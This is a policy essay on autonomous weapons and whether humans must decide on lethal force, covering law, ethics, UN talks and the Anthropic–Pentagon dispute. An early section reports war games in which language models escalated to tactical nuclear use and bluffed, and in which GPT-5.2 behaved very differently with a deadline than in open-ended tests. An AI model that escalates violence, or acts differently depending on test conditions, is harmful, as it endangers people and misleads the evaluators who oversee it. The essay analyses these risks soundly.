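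Kuntz relied on public information, so better tools may exist in secret. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 suggests that officials may not wait for them. According to *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

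The armed forces test language models before using them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate each new version of Claude by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with earlier results and with human responses. This is a sensible way to check whether a model summarises intelligence well, but it is less useful for finding out what the model would do in an unprecedented crisis.

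### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London ran war games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which were described without numbers showing how severe each was. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was accidental.

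The models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

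In the last column, Gemini chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear move to the maximum. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 percent of the games, but this figure does not measure actual use of the weapons. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

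For anyone who tests military AI, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2's behaviour in games without a deadline was a poor guide to its behaviour in games with one. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of games and lost every game. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have called the model too passive and approved it as safe. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not account for the whole change.

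Older studies found similar tendencies in now outdated models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which all five models escalated at first, though peaceful moves were more common overall and nuclear attacks were rare. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. In another 2024 study, which Payne describes, models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

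These games are weak evidence about real weapons. Nobody died in them, each of Payne's games had a winner, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game to win. No people played Payne's version, so it can't show that people would have done better. All three companies have since released stronger models. No armed force is known to want a language model to run a nuclear crisis, which is a very different job from recognising a truck. Still, the games give commanders a good reason to be wary of a model's advice on whether to escalate.

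### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The biggest public fight over the reliability of military AI began with a Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, that Anthropic won in July 2025. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

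Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based the weapons ban mainly on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also doubted that such weapons could match the judgement of trained soldiers without safeguards that do not exist yet. But he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable, an offer the Pentagon had not accepted.

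The Pentagon's main answer was that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and that no company would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

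The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier which keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain about what they can rely on. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would be unreasonable with a missile on its way. However, the limits were only contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

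Amodei refused on 26 February. Michael called him "a liar" with a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to comply. Hegseth then announced that he would label the company a risk, and formally did so on 3 March under two laws.

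In a memo supporting the decision, Michael argued that Claude was unreliable because it could "drift", meaning get worse as Anthropic added new data, and because the company might disable or alter it during an operation. Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the evidence contradicted Michael, since a deployed Claude model is static, Anthropic cannot reach it or shut it down, and an update means replacing the whole model. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a contract. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and struck down the designation under one of the laws.

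The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the San Francisco case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

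Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining a military operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called Anthropic's model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box". The judges treated the model's unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its systems, though Anthropic had cited it as a reason to keep the model out of autonomous weapons.

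On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it.

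Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely run a weapon, and the Pentagon does not seem to have argued that it could. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, which suggests its objection was sincere. But the company also told the Pentagon that dropping its limits would betray its values, so reliability was probably not its only reason. The dispute also concerned large general-purpose models, which are much more complex than the software that steers a small drone into a truck. Amodei described the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine as vital.

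### Machine against soldier

The strongest reply to this view is that people are unreliable too. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. They believed it was a fighter diving towards them, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Navy investigators put much of the blame on stress. About a quarter of the Americans killed in action in the 1991 Gulf War died from friendly fire. People fall for decoys too, as NATO pilots did in 1999 when Serbian forces used dummy tanks. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, so it could be far from perfect and still kill fewer people by mistake than human soldiers do.

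There is little public evidence that directly compares people with machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven's algorithms. In snow, the algorithms' accuracy fell below 30 percent. But image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and the figures don't measure how well the soldiers would have done after two nights without sleep.

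Machines do better at steering. Bondar estimated in 2025 that terminal guidance raised the share of Ukrainian attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Much of that gain came from resistance to jamming, and a person still picked the target. In 2020 a computer program beat an experienced American fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, but it had perfect information about the position of the pilot's aircraft. Developers of self-targeting drones argue that their software can identify targets more precisely than a remote pilot can in battle, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. They may be right about some targets, but the article gives no measurements.

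A fair test would show soldiers and software the same scenes, including civilians, decoys and bad weather, and put the soldiers under realistic stress. It would also test soldiers who use the software, since the alternative to an autonomous weapon is often a person with a good decision-support system. The Pentagon already compares Claude's answers with human ones, so it may have some of this evidence, but no public test seems to meet all these conditions.

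High average accuracy would not be enough, because every copy of a program makes the same mistakes. If 1,000 soldiers each misjudge 5 percent of vehicles for different reasons, an enemy can do little to exploit their errors. If 1,000 drones misjudge only 2 percent, but all of them mistake a certain type of ambulance for a rocket launcher, they could destroy every such ambulance in a city before anyone noticed, despite their better average. An enemy who discovered a similar flaw could also hide from all 1,000 drones at once. A force can reduce this risk by using several different models and stopping to check early results, though both would reduce the speed that made the drones attractive.

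Reliability explains fairly well why armed forces have been most willing to let machines fire by themselves at easily recognised targets such as missiles and radars. It doesn't explain why some forces will use a weapon they know is unreliable, as Russia did when it sent an experimental drone into a city. It is also a temporary reason, because software is improving much faster than soldiers are, and machines will probably make fewer mistakes than soldiers at more and more tasks. Amodei's objection was to using current models "today", and anyone who relied on it alone would have to drop it once a good enough test showed that the machines were reliable.

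## The view that law and morality require a person

A machine that identified targets better than any soldier would answer Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, but many lawyers and philosophers would still want a person to decide on attacks. Some of them think the law of war already requires this, and others think that killing by machine is wrong even when it is lawful.

### Three duties in every attack

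The law of war applies to autonomous weapons just as it does to rifles, and even governments that oppose a new treaty accept this. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the duties that matter most when a force chooses targets: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions. The 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons also sets out these duties. The United States is not a member of that treaty, but it accepts the basic duties as customary law, which binds every country.

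The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian who picks up a gun loses protection only while taking part in the fighting. Those who want a person to make these decisions argue that they depend on what people are doing and what they intend, which may not be obvious from how they look. A man with a rifle, for example, could be a sentry or a shepherd. In 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut used gestures to plead with the crew of a Ukrainian drone that was attacking him, and the crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because they might kill people who are trying to surrender.

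The duty of distinction is a strong reason to have a person decide on attacks against people and ordinary vehicles, but a weak one for attacks on tanks and warships. Engineers could train software to recognise raised hands as a sign of surrender, though some soldiers would soon learn to raise them and then shoot. A tank is a military object wherever it is parked. The ICRC contrasts such targets with a civilian bus that briefly carries troops and has gone back to ordinary passengers by the time a weapon hits it. When in doubt, a drone can also hold fire, since nobody on its side dies if the enemy shoots first.

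Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The treaty doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. An international court that tried crimes from the wars in Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. Those who think only a person can weigh harm against advantage rely on that standard. They add that the value of destroying a bridge depends on the rest of the campaign and may disappear overnight if the enemy retreats by another road.

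Supporters of automation reply that a commander can do the weighing beforehand, such as by letting a weapon attack only where civilians are unlikely to be hurt. On open sea with no civilian ships, there is no civilian harm to weigh. People are also inconsistent. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), by Daniel Statman and colleagues, reported that military officers and academic experts who judged the same hypothetical attacks differed widely over how many civilian deaths were acceptable. This disagreement is also a problem for automation, because engineers would have no agreed answers to train the software on. And if reasonable people disagree about the answer, it matters more who gives it and whether that person has to defend it.

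The treaty places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which implies that they are people. They must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is wrong. The last of these is the hardest to automate, because the reason for calling off an attack may be one that nobody thought to list in advance.

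But a person who can intervene doesn't always help. In April 1999 a NATO airman was steering a bomb by video towards a railway bridge in Serbia when a passenger train appeared, too late for him to turn the bomb away. A machine programmed to detect trains would at least react faster, and an uncrewed drone can circle for an hour to check whether a train is coming.

These duties fall on people, but they don't determine how soon before an attack those people must decide. A commander who released a weapon for 30 minutes over a desert known to hold only enemy tanks could probably meet all these duties without seeing any particular tank, but one who released it for a week over a town probably couldn't. The ICRC's proposals fit this reading. It wants prohibitions "additional and complementary to" the existing law, which it wouldn't need if that law already required a person to approve every attack.

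### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made the best-known moral objection to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom the court could fairly try when the aircraft made the choice.

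The programmers may have warned that the aircraft would sometimes attack the wrong target. They also could not predict everything it would do, because it learns from experience. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the mission knowing it was risky, but the more the aircraft decides for itself, the less the order explains why it bombed that column, and the less fair it is to punish the commander. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer.

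Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for each death. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody could fairly answer for the deaths they cause. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame themselves.

The strength of the argument depends on how independent the machine is. If Harpy hits a radar whose signature its users put in its library, they can answer for that much as they would for a missile strike. Users are less able to answer for the actions of AI agents of the kind Davidovic describes, which make and revise their own plans.

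*Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, argues that someone can still be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. Engineers accept that a small share of bridges will fail, and society holds someone responsible for setting that share. The same could apply to weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone kills the wrong person once in every 1,000 attacks and a defence minister approves it for 5,000 attacks. The minister should expect about five wrongful deaths. Although nobody chose which people would die, the minister accepted the risk and can be asked to justify it, or be sacked for failing to.

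Sparrow could reply that accepting a risk is a lesser wrong than bombing people who have surrendered, and that no minister would stand trial for accepting one. He would be right about the trial, but courts rarely punish soldiers for honest mistakes either. People made every decision in the mistaken Kabul drone strike of 2021, and the Pentagon punished none of them.

Governments still take the problem seriously. According to ThePrint, the chair of the UN expert group said some states want new rules because the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Sparrow's argument is a good reason to name an officer in advance who will answer for what a weapon does. It is a weaker reason to make that officer approve each shot, because an officer can be responsible for an earlier decision.

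### Dignity

Another objection would apply even if someone always took the blame. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that taking a life is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. He compares this to a trial, where a computer might predict verdicts accurately, but a court that let it convict people would deny them the human judgment they are owed.

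Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the argument in terms of dignity. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. He later argued that software treats a victim as a set of measurements that match a pattern, that the victim has nobody to appeal to, and that nobody has asked whether this particular person has to die.

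Diplomats often make the same argument. When a General Assembly committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm could perhaps determine what is legal but never what is ethical, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

Much ordinary warfare fails this test too. A gunner who shells a wood from 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it and can't hear them plead. Heyns could answer that the gunner still decides to kill whoever is there and has to live with it, but the same is true of an officer who sends an autonomous drone to the same wood. It is hard to see why killing people with the drone would insult their dignity if killing them with the shell would not.

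People sometimes spare an enemy when no rule requires it. George Orwell, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, had a chance to shoot a soldier who was running along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, because the man now looked to him like a fellow human being rather than a fascist. The law allowed him to shoot, and a machine that followed the law perfectly would probably have done so. But this kind of mercy requires someone who can see the target, so it is also an argument against artillery and many air strikes.

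The dignity argument could also require accepting more civilian deaths. If machines killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, someone who puts dignity first would have to tell the families of the additional victims that having a human decide was worth those deaths. Some people would accept that, just as they reject torture even when it might save lives. Their objection doesn't depend on a weapon's accuracy, so unlike Amodei's, it will still apply as the software improves.

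### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that machines could behave better than soldiers, breaking the law of war less often even if they aren't perfect. He developed this argument in US Army-funded research and in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009).

As evidence of how people behave in war, he cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq by Army medical researchers. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property when there was no need. Only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

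Arkin thinks a robot would avoid several causes of such behaviour. It has no life to protect, so it could wait until it was sure before firing. It would not act out of anger at the death of a fellow soldier. Nor would it distort new evidence to fit what it already expected, a human tendency that Arkin partly blames for the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report their crimes, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

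He designed software called an ethical governor to sit between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The governor checks each proposed attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks it unless the rules both allow and require it. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the map marked cemeteries as protected.

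That test was easy because the simulation told the software where the cemetery was and who the fighters were. American forces had faced a similar scene in Afghanistan in 2006, and they too held fire because of their rules. The governor showed that software can apply a clear rule to facts it already has, but most of the difficulty in applying distinction and proportionality is in getting the facts and deciding cases where the rule is vague.

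Soldiers also commit some crimes because their leaders want them to. Governments planned the worst massacres of the twentieth century, and fear and rage had little to do with them. A robot would carry out such a plan unless its owners had installed a governor to block unlawful attacks and left it on, whereas human soldiers occasionally refuse. At My Lai in 1968, when American troops were murdering Vietnamese villagers, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and some of the survivors and got those villagers out.

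Arkin's case is still serious for a force that intends to obey the law, because the duty of precaution could become an argument for machines rather than against them. That duty requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. If tests showed that a machine hit fewer civilians than a pilot did in some type of attack, a commander who had the machine but used the pilot would have to justify that choice. Arkin has supported a moratorium until such tests exist, and he expects the machines to do narrow jobs alongside soldiers.

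### What governments would agree to

In September 2026, governments partly wrote the view that law and morality require a person into the expert group's text on control and human judgement. The text also covers accountability and ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The chair called it "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a preparatory meeting held the following week.

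Negotiators made substantial cuts to the text in its final hours. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the United States, Russia and others insisted on removing references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. Brazil complained at the preparatory meeting that the final version also did not recognise a ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate or limit, a ban Brazil considers part of existing law. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

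The last change matters most here. Governments could all agree that human judgement is necessary, but they could not all agree that someone has to look at the target.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law and that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States praised the text on control and judgement and asked for more time, probably several years, to work out how existing law applies. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, says that both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules and that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement.

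Israel also opposes a binding treaty, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). In earlier rounds of talks, it argued that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by striking more precisely.

The United States, Russia and Israel have also opposed much milder measures. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 167 to 5 to hold informal discussions on military AI, with these three countries, North Korea and Burundi voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States had supported the previous year's version of the resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that it now objected to "centralised control over a critical technology".

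Most countries want to go further. In October 2026, 163 states backed the General Assembly committee resolution, slightly more than the year before, when 156 voted in favor, 5 voted against and 8 abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Such resolutions aren't binding, and a government can vote for one without wanting a strict treaty. A better measure is the number of states that support a legally binding instrument, which was 98 halfway through the Geneva conference in November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

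Before that conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. Supporters want a treaty soon that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other groups, warned that the weapons could otherwise "become entrenched in military practice". The ICRC agrees. It fears that police forces and criminals would obtain any weapon built to target people, and human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort.

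The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with less than that. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so governments agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The experts have two extra years, in which they are also to recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Any one of the convention's 128 members could have blocked a stronger outcome, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

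More than two or three governments share responsibility for the result. RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, reports that diplomats accused Russia of dragging out the talks in bad faith and described the Americans as looking for a compromise. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, though France had said in September that it could accept negotiations. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were willing to. A protocol may not restrict China much, because few real weapons fit its definition of an unacceptable one.

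Singapore made the best case for waiting when it told the preparatory meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective without the countries that build and use these weapons. That is a fair point about enforcement, but it also gives those countries a reason to stay out.

### What the public thinks

Treaty supporters often say that the public is on their side. Public opinion has some legal weight because the Martens clause, a passage in the law of war dating from 1899, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Polls that Ipsos ran for campaigners in 2018 and around the end of 2020 found that about three in five people opposed autonomous weapons.

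A newer and more detailed survey had less clear results. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. Three were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three were finding targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention.

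In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average, and the automatic defence system came last. Support fell as the software did more by itself, and it fell further for lethal uses. So people care whether a human is involved. But the average rating for the automatic system was below the middle of the scale only in Britain, and only slightly, at 3.89. In the other eight countries, the average respondent leaned slightly towards calling it appropriate.

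Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected to lethal autonomy on principle, for instance whether they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. On a standardised scale where 0 means no connection, the link between this objection and people's ratings was −0.02 for the six uses together and −0.17 for the automatic defence system alone. Support for that system was much more strongly connected with the belief that AI benefits society, at 0.74. People who favoured using military force were also more supportive of military AI, and so, surprisingly, were people who saw AI as risky. They may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own country needs to have it.

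The question described a defensive system, so an attack drone that hunts people would probably have scored lower. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more reason to think about such weapons. Even so, the ratings look more like mild unease than a public conscience that would punish a government for fielding the weapon. A government could probably overcome that unease by saying that the system protects its soldiers.

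### Restraint or habit

No treaty on autonomous weapons requires a person to approve each attack, and the general law of war does not forbid machines from choosing some targets. Law could still explain why people stay in control if armed forces had given up useful weapons because of it. Such cases are hard to find because armed forces rarely say why they hold back a weapon.

The British Brimstone missile partly supports this view. It was designed for use against columns of tanks, and it could search an area with its own radar and pick out armoured vehicles. The Royal Air Force couldn't use it in Afghanistan because the rules of engagement required a person to identify the target. So in 2008 the makers added a laser seeker that let the aircrew point out the target, and the missile was then used in combat. But law was probably only part of the explanation, since the Taliban had no tank columns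 and British commanders had other good reasons not to kill Afghan farmers.

A treaty can also stop a weapon before armies depend on it. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, under the same convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons, and armies have largely kept to the ban. The promise was easy to make because a laser that blinds soldiers does little that a rifle can't. The ban on anti-personnel mines has been harder to keep. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave it because they feared a Russian invasion. These law-abiding democracies decided they wanted mines even though mines kill whoever steps on them.

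Governments also resist rules that would require only what they say they already do. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that people would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 all three voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems. They may have had other objections to the text, but the vote shows that a government can keep people in charge while refusing to be bound to do so. The same seems true of conventional weapons. The September text describes what armed forces were already willing to do, and the parts removed from it were those that would have restricted them.

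Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and Hendrik Huelss have argued since 2018 that armed forces set standards of acceptable behaviour through the way they design, test and use weapons, often long before any public debate. Bode therefore thinks diplomats and lawyers are looking in the wrong place for the norm on human control. Her main evidence comes from air defence. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), she and Tom Watts examined 28 air defence systems and concluded that decades of added automation had left many operators with too little time and information to question the system.

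No government announced that it was reducing the human role. Each upgrade was a reasonable response to faster missiles, and the smaller role gradually became normal. When diplomats later discussed what counts as human control, many of them treated the upgraded systems as obviously acceptable. The American directive similarly exempts them from senior review.

Bode's account explains why the word "control" can stay in official documents while its meaning changes. Its weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. On this account, practice weakens the norm if armed forces automate more attacks and strengthens it if Ukrainian crews steer millions of drones by hand. The theory doesn't predict which will happen, because that depends on what commanders find useful.

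The requirement for a person may change through official definitions. The Pentagon now defines a human in the loop as someone who initiates actions, and it adopted that definition without a treaty or a vote.

Law affects how people make decisions about force more than it affects whether people, rather than machines, make them. Lawyers sit in targeting meetings, commanders set casualty limits, and manufacturers deny that their drones have killed anyone without a human order. These practices make it awkward for an armed force to release machines that independently find and attack people in a town. The law restricts such machines much less at sea or in an empty desert, yet armed forces still have people approve most attacks on ships and vehicles there, so they must have reasons besides law.

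## The view that commanders and political leaders want to keep the decision

Self-interest may explain why commanders have people approve attacks on ships and desert convoys even when the law would let a machine choose the targets. An officer who leaves the choice to software will probably still take the blame if the weapon hits the wrong target. A president who does the same may find it harder to keep a small war from growing.

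### Who takes the blame

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their troops' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An American military commission applied a harsh version in 1945, when it sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for massacres in the Philippines without proof that he had ordered them. The rule covers subordinates, and a drone isn't legally a subordinate, so a court might struggle to apply it to an autonomous weapon. But prosecutions are rare, and most officers have more reason to worry about their careers.

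Navies are especially strict about holding captains responsible for whatever happens on their ships. In June 2017 the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a cargo ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. The Navy removed the captain from command even though he had been asleep in his cabin. An officer who remembers that case will think hard before leaving a gun in automatic mode overnight.

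An officer's interests can therefore differ from the army's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hit the wrong vehicle in 4 attacks out of 100 and a machine does so in 2. The army would do better with the machine. But an officer who approved a mistaken attack can show investigators the video and explain why the truck looked like a launcher, while one who let the machine choose has to explain why nobody checked the target. If investigators forgive most honest misjudgements but few decisions to leave the choice to software, the officer is less likely to be punished when people choose the targets, even though they make more mistakes.

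Officials strengthen this incentive when they promise that someone will always answer for an attack. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said in 2023 that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force", a line quoted by Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, introduced the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Congress has not passed it. People who will answer for a result usually want a say in it, although someone can be responsible for an attack without having approved it.

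Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks armed forces should have people set an AI system's limits beforehand and watch for signs that it is failing, instead of relying on them to overrule it on single targets under pressure. He would also extend blame to the engineers who design a weapon and the officials who buy it, using the distinctions military justice already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate crimes. Sharing blame this way would weaken an officer's motive for keeping the final decision. It would also be hard to do, since many of the engineers work for private companies and a general can't dismiss them.

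### Careers and service identity

Officers also resist technology that threatens the jobs they have trained for. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that getting the Air Force to send more drones to Iraq and Afghanistan was "like pulling teeth". In 2013 the Pentagon created a medal for drone and cyber operators that ranked above the Bronze Star. Veterans objected that recipients would have risked nothing, and the Pentagon dropped the medal about two months later. The Navy landed an experimental attack drone on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but later turned the planned successor into a tanker, the MQ-25. Critics suspected pilots of protecting their missions, though the Navy also badly needed tankers.

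This kind of resistance can fade quickly. By 2011 the Air Force was training more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots combined, because flying drones had become a career. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a British study based partly on interviews with defence practitioners, predicts that AI will change military identity as it spreads through command posts. Service identity also explains why militaries keep pilots better than it explains why they keep human control, since a pilot could fly an aircraft whose software picks the targets.

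### What soldiers and officers tell researchers

The best-known study of soldiers' trust in unmanned weapons is about drones that people fly remotely. In 2014 and early 2015, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American ground controllers and observers, who direct air strikes close to their own troops, on whether they would choose crewed aircraft or drones in different situations. The controllers preferred crewed aircraft when troops on the ground were under fire, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. They wanted "pilots with skin in the game", as Macdonald and Schneider put it in a line quoted in a later War on the Rocks article.

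Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They could not find the point at which enough confidence produces trust. Controllers who had worked more with drones liked them slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. On average, controllers had used drones for only 20 percent of the strikes they directed. Participants recruited one another, so they may not have been typical.

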